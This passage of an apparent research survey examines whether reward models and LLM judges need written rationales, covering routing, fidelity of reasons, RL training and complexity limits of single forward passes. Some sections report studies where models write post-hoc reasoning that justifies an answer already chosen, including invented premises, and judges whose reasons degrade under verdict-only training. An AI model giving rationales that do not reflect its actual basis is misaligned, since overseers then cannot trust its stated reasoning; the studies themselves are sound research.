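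These figures underestimate how many verdicts could skip reasoning. On RM-Bench, the 8B hybrid reasoned about 5,102 decisions, but the rationale corrected a wrong fast verdict in only 906 of them (18%). The hybrid missed just 46 errors that reasoning would have fixed. A perfect router would use reasoning only where it corrects the fast verdict, which is 12% of decisions on RM-Bench and 26% on JudgeBench. The hybrid reasoned about 64% and 92%, respectively. On JudgeBench, a looser rule that used only the margin saved 28.8% of the tokens and scored 73.4, a point above full reasoning, although a point is only seven decisions.

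Finding the items that reasoning would help is difficult because low confidence signals a likely error, whether or not reasoning can fix it. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) studied this problem in *ThinkJev*, using untrained Qwen models on multiple-choice decisions, not reward modelling. Their router sent 97.8% of chess puzzles to the slow mode of a 27-billion-parameter model, but reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Over all 8,359 decisions, the router had to send about 62% to the slow mode to stay within about a point of the accuracy of full reasoning. For three of the four models they tested, asking the model whether it could make the decision at a glance was a better guide than confidence.

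Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, trained a router, a small separate network that predicts from a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses whether a rationale is worth the extra computation. On data like its training set, the router did as well as reasoning about every pair, or better, with about half the computation. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which it had not trained on, it still did better than choosing at random which pairs to reason about.

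*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, a system that uses agreement between samples to determine whether to reason at length. It first generates five short answers. If at least four agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning and a separate scorer chooses among them. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it skipped the long reasoning for 58% of items. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when it reasoned about every item, and the average time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The paper's text gives the reduction in time as 62%, but these measurements show a 35% reduction.

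That test involves solving problems, not judging responses, so it does not show how many verdicts could skip a rationale. E-GRM's scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench do not show this either, because they are within 0.4 points of those of RM-R1, an earlier generative judge, in every category and at every model size.

A fast reward model can also pass uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues list the combined system's best results as 91.6 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench. The system scored 93.6 on the easy part of RM-Bench but 65.3 on the hard part. Perhaps the reward model confidently preferred the wrong responses there because of their elaborate style, so those pairs were not passed to the judge.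 The design cannot isolate the value of reasoning, because the stronger judge also has more knowledge.

### Where a rationale makes the scores worse

Some of the clearest evidence against reasoning comes from passage reranking, in which a search system reorders its retrieved passages by relevance. The task resembles pointwise reward modelling, because the model reads a query and one passage and returns a score. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 386,000 examples, training one version to write a rationale before answering "true" or "false" and the other to answer immediately. The training was otherwise the same, so this comparison is more even than Wu and colleagues'.

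The direct rerankers scored higher than the reasoning rerankers at every size. The scores, out of 100, measure how close to the top a model ranks the best passages. On MS MARCO, a standard search collection, the direct rerankers led by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7 at 3 billion and 5.0 at 7 billion. On BRIGHT, a benchmark designed to require reasoning, they led by 3.4, 1.0 and 3.2 points. When Jedidi and colleagues kept the 7B reasoning model from writing a rationale, its score rose by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3.0 on BRIGHT.

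Writing a rationale made the 7B reasoning model generally better at sorting passages into relevant and irrelevant, but it made the model worse at ranking them. Once the model had reasoned that a passage was relevant, it gave "true" a probability close to 1, so it could not rank a good passage above an adequate one. On one test set, 11.4% of the direct model's scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with almost none of the reasoning model's.

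Reasoning does not always harm reranking. The 7-billion-parameter reranker in *REARANK* (2025) learned to reason through reinforcement learning on only 179 annotated queries, and it clearly outperformed its baseline. That gain may come partly from the training rather than the reasoning.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found the same polarisation in models that detect unsafe text and hallucinations (claims that a source document does not support). Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But a deployed safety filter must rarely block harmless text, so they also set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe examples. At that setting, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe examples without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote its rationale. The model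 is as confident in errors of this kind as in its most confident correct verdicts, so no threshold can separate them.

Ding and colleagues also found that confidence grows faster than accuracy during reasoning. To make probabilities match the actual error rate, they divide the raw token values by a fitted constant, which was 1.61 before any reasoning and 4.07 after a full rationale. In a two-way classifier, this correction makes the probabilities better calibrated but leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so it would not recover the unsafe texts that Chegini and colleagues' model missed. Combining the scores from the two modes did help, because the direct scores kept some of the finer differences between examples that were lost after the rationale.

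If a pointwise judge used in reinforcement learning scores eight acceptable responses near 1, the policy learns little from the differences between them, no matter how accurate the judge's decisions are. Pairwise benchmarks can easily miss this weakness.

### The items that carry the gap

The next table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy by category, in points, when a model reasons before its verdict.

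| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues, 4B, untrained | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.5 | +7.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | +6.3 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +5.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, 7B | +1.7 | +0.7 | −4.8 | +10.5 |
| Guo and colleagues, 32B | −1.4 | −4.0 | +1.2 | +7.4 |

The Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, is the only one with a gain of more than 5 points in every row. Chat Hard contains subtle comparisons in which style can mislead the judge. Reasoning first raised the untrained model's score there by almost 19 points, but it raised the trained models' scores by about 2 points at most and lowered one of them. Preference labels may have been enough to teach the direct judges what to look for in these pairs. The labels narrowed the gap in mathematics and code but did not close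 it. The 8B model's large gain on Chat is an exception, and it is partly due to a weak fast mode, which scored below the 4B model's.

The other benchmarks follow the same pattern. On RM-Bench, reasoning raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' 4B model by 14.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 in code, but only 0.8 in chat and 1.3 in safety. On JudgeBench, the same model gained 10.2 points on reasoning items and lost 5.6 on knowledge items. Zhang and colleagues also found the largest gains in mathematics and code for their untrained judges, and small or negative ones in safety and knowledge. They read individual cases and found that rationales sometimes hurt by bringing in considerations irrelevant to the request.

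*JudgeLRM* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason by reinforcement learning with a judge fine-tuned from the same base model. The reasoning judge's lead grew by about 2 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a domain's tasks that required reasoning. The two judges learned by different methods, so the size of the lead is less informative than how it changes with that share.

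Safety verdicts seem to depend more on knowing the rules than on reasoning step by step. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B model scored 95.3 with a written safety rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7 with reasoning and no rubric. A direct scorer could take such rules from its prompt or learn them from labelled examples.

Larger models need a rationale less often. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, found that reasoning helped small models more than large ones, and helped more on verifiable reasoning tasks than on open-ended ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy. On hard comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent when they had to answer immediately, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

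Larger models still benefit from reasoning on problems with several dependent steps. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the overall gain from reasoning was 26.5 points for a 4B model and still 20.5 for a 27B one. Reasoning raised the 27B model's accuracy only from 95.5% to 97.5% when sorting customer requests by intent, but from 35.5% to 99.0% on date comparisons and from 37.5% to 100% on multi-step arithmetic. The gap that remains after training and scaling is therefore mostly in items where the judge must work out an intermediate result, such as a sum or the output of a program, before it can tell which response is right.

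## What a written rationale adds to a verdict

In a written rationale, a judge can work out intermediate results, recall relevant facts, and state the standard it is applying. The rationale can also leave a record for people to check. To match the judge's verdicts, a reward model that writes no rationale has to make up for only the uses that change the verdict.

### One wrong unit, four contributions

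Suppose a user asks how long a pump delivering 12 litres a minute takes to fill an empty tank of 3 by 2 by 1.5 metres. One response is "750 minutes" and the other is "750 hours". They have the same tone, layout and number. A rule of thumb such as "big tanks take hours" would favour the wrong answer, "750 hours".

A judge that writes a rationale can work through the problem in steps. It can first calculate that the tank holds 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 cubic metres, or 9,000 litres, and then that the pump, at 12 litres per minute, takes 9,000 ÷ 12 = 750 minutes. Each result is in the text when the judge starts the next step, and every token it writes adds another forward pass. A direct scorer would have to do the same work in a single pass.

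The rationale also includes a recalled fact, that a cubic metre holds 1,000 litres. Later steps can use the fact once it is written down, but writing a rationale cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. A direct scorer built on the same base model starts with the same facts but has to retrieve and apply them in one pass.

A rationale can also state how much a wrong unit matters. A judge that grades the arithmetic might rate the two responses nearly equal, while one that checks whether the user can act on the answer would reject "750 hours" outright. Stating the criterion first steers the rest of the rationale towards it. Of the rationale's contributions, the criterion is the easiest to supply elsewhere, because a developer can write it once and put it in every prompt, as Jayarao and colleagues did with their safety rubric. *Through the Judge's Eyes* describes a way to recover such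 criteria from old annotations that contain only labels. A language model generates reasoning that could have led to each label, a filter discards the reasoning that does not fit, and the rest is used to help write clearer guidelines.

Finally, a written rationale leaves a record of the judge's reasoning. A reader can check "the rate is per minute, so the answer is in minutes" in a few seconds, whereas scores of 1.5 and −0.5 show no reasoning to check. A direct scorer can match the judge without this record, because the record does not affect the verdict, but training cannot make a single number convey the same reasoning.

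### Whether the verdict waits for the text

The computation, facts and criteria that a rationale adds matter only if the verdict depends on what the judge writes. The judge's hidden states might already favour one response when the judge starts to write, and the rationale might only justify that choice.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found this pattern in language models on general reasoning tasks. A linear probe on the hidden states could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the answer, and the model then wrote reasoning to justify the new answer. In some cases the model invented false premises, in some it drew a conclusion that did not follow from true premises, and in a considerable share it did both.

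For judges, the most extensive evidence comes from *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), which compared the verdicts of 50 judges, read from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, with the output of probes trained on the same judges' hidden states. One test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the probes agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that lead reflects length, since always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

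On JudgeBench the probes detected almost no signal. They scored 54.8%, compared with 54.5% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both response orders. A different kind of probe might do better, but the contrast fits the tank example. In one pass, a model may well encode that a polished answer ignores the instruction without encoding a result it has not yet computed.

This matters for direct scorers because a probe of this kind is close to a scalar head on a frozen language model. The LLMBar result means that some of the judgement people attribute to a rationale is already available to such a head. Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence that a probe can read the preference from the hidden states and that changing those states changes the verdict. They leave open whether the judge used the information the probe reads. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes only the first kind of claim. It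 found that, in four judges, hidden states before the verdict predict whether the verdict will flip when the responses change places.

Another kind of experiment changes an irrelevant detail and checks whether the judge's explanation changes too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older system that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries fixed and attached true source labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge or nothing. The judges often rationalised, changing their explanations to fit labels that carried no evidence about quality. Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, and lock them before scoring and ranking the summaries. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. The order of writing therefore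 matters, which would be hard to explain if the text had no influence on the verdict.

Earlier results also show that the written rationale has some influence on the verdict. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning reversed their 8-billion-parameter model's immediate verdict on 16% of RM-Bench decisions and on a much larger share of JudgeBench decisions. A rationale that only defended the immediate verdict could not have reversed so many. But on the other 84% of RM-Bench decisions, the model reached the same verdict with or without reasoning.

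In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning about mathematics problems influenced its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step, had the model complete it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and the chance of reaching its original answer did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

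Du and colleagues also found that 61% of a small model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 24% when it was off. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but their measure doesn't quite support that, because every completion still contained the rest of the reasoning. A high chance of success at the start means that almost any rationale the model goes on to write will lead to the correct answer, but the model may still need to write one.

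### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's text can influence the verdict and still give bad reasons for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested the reasons of 19 language models against those of people. They started from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which expert annotators explain their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons. Each model then listed its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched the two lists one to one. If $S_k$ is the total score of the best matching on item $k$ and $|R_k|$ is the number of human reasons, then

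$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

The one-to-one rule stops a vague reason such as "B follows the instructions better" from matching several human reasons at once.

In one test item, the user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and a line about playing in advance. The annotators noted that response A omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that response B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the annotators' reasons, but o3-mini praised B's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, and none of its reasons matched. Over the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

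Even the best models scored only about 0.4. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, since a judge that lists five reasons can match at most 71% of them when humans gave seven. A judge can also have a sound reason that no annotator mentioned.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a verdict spuriously correct if the judge picks the right response but its rationale misses the decisive difference between the responses. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy and $s$ is the share of its correct verdicts that are spurious, its fidelity score is $a(1-s)$. On the HelpSteer3 test, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 74.1% and a spurious share of 40.0%, so its fidelity was 44.5%.

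A pairwise judge has only two options, so some of its correct verdicts will inevitably rest on bad reasoning or luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast this with mathematics problems, where faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number. Suppose a judge finds the decisive flaw in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

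Several judges in Lai and colleagues' test had an accuracy near 75% but very different spurious shares: 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, Guo, Chi and colleagues' larger reasoning judge. A share far above a third suggests that the judge often picks the winner by some feature that the annotators did not consider decisive, or that it detects the flaw but leaves it out of its rationale. A share can fall far below a third because a strong judge may disagree with a label for considered reasons that the annotators did not share, rather than because it guessed.

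These percentages depend heavily on who checks the reasons. On HelpSteer3 pairs, Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 12.4%, while Wang, Wang and colleagues put it at 26.1%. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference rationales and to compare other rationales with them, so Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of 5.6% deserves little weight. Their check against people was reassuring but small, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.90 on 53 items.

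A judge's unsound reasons may harm the policies trained against it. Lai and colleagues trained policies against several judges and found that the policies' average performance had a correlation of 0.947 with the judges' fidelity on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy, low fidelity and a policy whose performance collapsed. For the six Qwen3 judges, the correlations calculated from their tables are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and six judges are too few to establish a difference that small.

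### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Developers usually train a generative judge by reinforcement learning on its verdicts alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

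R-Align rewards the judge only if the verdict is right and a second model confirms that the rationale names the decisive difference. Two papers from November 2026 describe methods that supervise the stages of the evaluation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-GRM. The method is based on the observation that a sound evaluation has to choose the right criteria, compare the responses on each and combine the results. A label on the final verdict supervises only the last step. STEP-GRM uses reference criteria to guide the choice of criteria and trains a separate model to check each comparison. The checking model sees one criterion at a time and never sees the final verdict, so a judge that favours the same response on every criterion earns no credit for comparisons where the checker disagrees.

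In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the judge list the differences between the responses, separate the material ones from matters of style, and derive its criteria from the material ones. In the tank example, the unit would be the only difference on the list. To produce training examples, they show the model that writes the criteria only the prompt and the list of differences, which makes it harder for the model to invent a criterion that suits the response it prefers.

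The table shows results on tests built from HelpSteer3. Process consistency is how closely the judge's criteria agree with people's, and local accuracy is the share of comparisons the judge gets right on the criteria that match.

| System and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict only | Reward for the reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align, 14B: verdict accuracy | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
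| R-Align, 14B: spurious correctness | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| STEP-GRM: verdict accuracy | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| STEP-GRM: process consistency | 30.2 | 27.4 | 35.3 |
| STEP-GRM: local accuracy | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| RightDiff: verdict accuracy | 74.5 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| RightDiff: spurious correctness | 10.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |

The two rates of spurious correctness were measured by different procedures, so only changes within a row are meaningful. In all three systems, rewarding only the verdict made verdicts slightly more accurate and reasons worse. An exception is Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge, whose rate of spurious correctness on the same test fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

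If a judge's verdicts improve while its reasons get worse, the verdicts cannot depend closely on those reasons, and the judge may be learning surface cues instead. Training RightDiff's starting model on verdicts alone raised its RewardBench score from 84.2 to 85.4 but lowered its score on RM-Bench, which penalises judging by style, from 73.5 to 71.8. When Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own rationale, so training has to maintain the link between the two.

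Better reasons seem to bring better verdicts, although the size of the benefit varies. When Wang, Liu and colleagues supervised the reasons of their two judges, the judges scored 9.1 and 6.3 points higher on JudgeBench than with verdict-only training, and 3.1 and 2.2 points higher on RM-Bench. The gains in verdict accuracy in the table are 0.8 to 2.6 points. R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge hardly gained, with changes of −0.1 to 0.6 points on three benchmarks.

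Scores for the written reasons probably overstate the improvement, because each system trains on references much like those used to grade it, and a judge can learn to phrase its reasons in the same style. Learning that style is less likely to explain higher verdict accuracy.

### The spread that a rationale removes

Reasoning first can also make scores less fine-grained, both for language models that rate responses on a scale and for Jedidi and colleagues' reranker. When a language model writes a rationale before rating a response, the probability often concentrates on one score, so the mean of the distribution barely differs from the most likely score.

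Leaving out the rationale widens the judge's distribution over possible scores and often makes the judge more accurate if the developer uses the mean of that distribution. For judges that score one response at a time, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the most likely score.

In the tank example, suppose a third response says "about 12 hours", close to the correct 12.5. After working out the exact answer, a judge might give both this response and "750 hours" the lowest score with near certainty. Before the judge writes its rationale, however, its score probabilities may rank "about 12 hours" above "750 hours", which is wrong by a factor of 60.

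A developer can recover some of the spread by sampling several rationales. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that a majority vote does not distinguish a narrow split from a strong consensus, and proposes a calibration method that uses the whole pattern of votes, including ties. Sampling several rationales multiplies the compute needed for an already slow judge. A direct scorer already produces graded scores, so a developer should not train it to copy the near-certainty of a judge that has written a rationale.

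### How much is left to internalise

If part of a rationale doesn't affect the verdict, a direct scorer has less to learn than the length of the text suggests. It doesn't have to reproduce 750 tokens of analysis when the judge would have given the same verdict immediately, and it can ignore praise that the judge wrote after choosing a winner.

If better rationales make better verdicts, the direct scorer has more to learn, and the accuracy it must match rises as generative judges improve. Both consequences can hold, because the rationale doesn't change the verdict on most items, but on items like the tank, a judge that checks the unit will be more accurate than one that praises the layout. To match that judge, a direct scorer has to reproduce the effect of the check.

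It is unclear how much of the benefit of supervising a judge's reasons depends on the judge writing them out. Some of the training may teach the model which differences matter, and a direct scorer could learn that too. An experimenter could test this by measuring the judge's immediate verdicts before and after the training. If they improved as much as its reasoned verdicts, the benefit would not depend on writing the reasons. When Wu and colleagues trained their judge's slow mode, its immediate verdicts barely changed, but they rewarded only its verdicts, not its reasons.

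Spurious correctness also affects the choice of teacher. A student that sees only verdicts cannot tell which ones were reached by sound reasoning. If the judge chose "750 minutes" because shorter durations won more often in its training data, the student receives the right label for this pair but may learn the same preference for shorter durations from the judge's labels on many others.

### What an auditor loses

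An auditor who disputes a generative judge's verdict can look for the mistake in its rationale. If the rationale says that 9 cubic metres is 900 litres, the auditor knows what went wrong and can look for other verdicts with the same error. A direct scorer gives only a number. The auditor can still run tests, for instance by changing "hours" to "minutes" and checking whether the score rises, but must first suspect a particular fault.

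A written rationale's value depends on what the auditor wants from it. It is weak evidence of why the judge chose a response. Labels can change an explanation, a step that decided the verdict can look just like one that had no effect, and the reasons given for a correct verdict are often unsound. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that had changed a model's answer, even the better models performed well below what the data allowed.

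Checks for unfaithful reasoning are unreliable too. Researchers often insert a hint into the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions its influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A mention doesn't show that the model used the hint either, since it may repeat the hint only to reject it. Results also depend on which model checks the reasoning. When one model flagged reasoning as acknowledging a hint's influence, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for a stronger model. The test itself may therefore account for some of the apparent unfaithfulness. Du and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If so, a rationale would be most trustworthy on items like the tank, where a direct scorer is also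 most likely to fail.

A rationale is useful as an argument for the verdict even if it played no part in producing that verdict. A person can check whether "The rate is per minute, so the answer is in minutes" is true without knowing what happened inside the model. Checking by machine is harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues had language models decide whether 49 critiques were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time by itself and 92% of the time when it could compare the critique with a human one. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. Verdict-only training encourages vague reasons, which leave even a person with little to check.

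A developer who switches to a direct scorer can keep some of this value by having a generative judge write rationales for a sample of the responses, or for disputed scores. In a training step with 4,096 responses, a 1% sample is 41 rationales. These would show whether there is a good argument for each score. Cases where the judge argues for the opposite verdict would be worth having a person review. But the direct scorer never used these rationales, so the developer should not present them as the reasons for its scores.

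## How much reasoning fits in one forward pass

The main argument against full internalisation is that some verdicts take more computation than a direct scorer can do, whatever its training. It runs as follows:

1. Some verdicts need a longer sequence of dependent steps than one forward pass can carry out.
2. A written rationale supplies the missing steps, because the model reads each token it has written before it writes the next.
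3. Distillation changes a model's weights but not its number of layers.
4. A distilled direct scorer therefore has to guess on those verdicts.

Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups. A prompt lists a series of swaps between pairs of cups and asks where the coin ends up. A generative judge can write down the coin's position after each swap, so each step is easy. A direct scorer choosing between "cup 2" and "cup 5" must follow the whole series in a single forward pass. If the argument is right, the scorer will fail on a long enough series, no matter which teacher it learned from.

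### Fixed depth and written steps

A longer prompt gives each layer of a forward pass more tokens to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can read any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1).

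*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gains by writing steps before it answers. The first row of the table comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier work and applies to transformers that store numbers just precisely enough to count their tokens.

| Written steps for a prompt of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can solve |
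|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. In the cups example, the state is the coin's position. The last two rows assume slightly idealised versions of the transformer's attention and normalisation. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so a 750-token rationale on a 1,000-token prompt is close to the linear row, while a one-line critique might add very little.

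Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ steps can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. Roughly, it can write down the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs as needed. They also trained transformers on problems such as combining permutations and squaring a number repeatedly. Models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed altogether.

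These results also cover distillation. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. The paper proves that no transformer can beat the ceiling in one pass, or in any fixed number of passes. The proof doesn't depend on how the transformer was trained, so it also applies to a student that learned from a model that writes out its steps.

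A second theorem concerns what the steps contain. If $A$ is the accuracy of a model that writes its reasoning and $C$ is the ceiling, then

$$A - C \le \eta$$

where $\eta$ measures how far the model's written reasoning differs from the closest imitation that one pass could produce. It is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if the two never overlap. A rationale that a model could have produced in one pass, such as stock praise for the response it already prefers, therefore cannot lift accuracy above the ceiling. The useful rationales are those in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

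### What remains unproved

The claim that no single pass can follow the cups for arbitrarily many swaps rests on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes were equal, fixed-depth circuits could do it for any number of swaps.

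Work from 2026 extends the results that depend on the conjecture but does not prove it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses it to show that a transformer without written steps cannot, in general, find the end of a chain of links when the input mixes two chains. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August, says only that the classes transformers reach with written steps are "believed" to be more powerful than TC⁰. In September, He and colleagues still listed TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as an open problem and as their only unproved assumption.

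Some limits don't rely on unproven conjectures. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, falls into AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). On long random strings, these circuits do barely better than chance. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also cites unconditional limits for transformers with several layers. These limits depend on how much information the model's attention can carry.

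A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal would not necessarily help a developer, because training might never find a suitable circuit even if one exists. In one study, a small transformer had this problem on a related task that provably lies in TC⁰, reaching only a quarter of the possible accuracy on long inputs.

### How many steps fit

A model can follow more swaps in one pass than it has layers, because it does not have to process them one at a time. One layer could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and the next layer could combine the results. At that rate, 128 swaps would take only seven layers.

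He and colleagues measured the limit on a task as hard as the cups, in which a model combines a sequence of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. They trained small transformers to give the running result at every position without writing any steps. Models with two, four and eight layers followed about 8, 30 and 110 rotations respectively, so each doubling of depth raised the limit almost fourfold.

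Models that wrote the running result after every rotation solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 orientations. Models that wrote only some of the running results also did no better than guessing. A four-layer model could combine about 30 rotations in one pass, so depth alone can't explain that failure, and training seems to have been the obstacle.

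General language models do much worse at the same task when it is described in words. Given four rotations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found the final orientation 62% of the time after reasoning. Without reasoning, no Qwen3 model from 4 to 32 billion parameters exceeded 3%, even though a two-layer network trained for the task could follow eight rotations. The comparison is loose because the large models also had to read the rotations from a description. Still, their failure on four steps is weak evidence of what their depth would allow. Distillation could in principle teach them some of the skill they lack, although a reward model has to fit many kinds of computation into the same layers.

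Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, looked at which parts of the text supply the extra steps. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multiplication. When it answered directly, it began to struggle with three-digit numbers, but with written steps it was almost always right. Removing everything except the numbers and symbols from those steps made little difference. When the researchers changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model continued with the altered value and ended up with 59,471 instead of 59,451. If it was multiplying by 1, however, it often copied the other number and ignored the altered digit.

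If rationales work the same way, a student only needs to reproduce the intermediate values that affect the verdict, which may be a small part of a 750-token text. But these values depend on one another, so computing even a few of them in one pass can be hard.

### Shown work and bare answers

Judging a response usually takes less work than solving the problem, because the response often includes its working. For example, if a coin starts under cup 1 and the cups are then swapped, two responses might each list the coin's position after every swap.

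| Cups swapped | Response A | Response B | Does B's line follow from its previous line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

Response B makes one mistake, in the third line, and the later lines follow correctly from the wrong position. A scorer can check each line using only that line, the line before it and one swap, so it can check all six lines at the same time and then test whether every check succeeded. With 600 swaps, it would need 600 small checks side by side, but no more layers.

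If the responses say only "cup 2" and "cup 5", the scorer has no lines of working to check and has to follow the coin through every swap, which is the original problem. The same answer can be easy or hard to judge depending on how much working the response includes.

He and colleagues draw this conclusion for models that grade solutions. One pass is enough if each step can be derived in one pass from the problem and a limited number of earlier steps. It may not be enough if the solution skips a long calculation with a phrase such as "after simplifying". They argue that if the solution is only a final answer, a model that could check it in one pass could also solve the problem in one pass. This is clearly true for the cups, because a solver could check all five positions at once and pick the one that passes.

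That argument applies only to bare answers that a direct scorer has no easy way to check. For example, a response might give the factors of 8,051 as 83 and 97. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication, and multiplication is in TC⁰. The scorer can likewise check a solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation.

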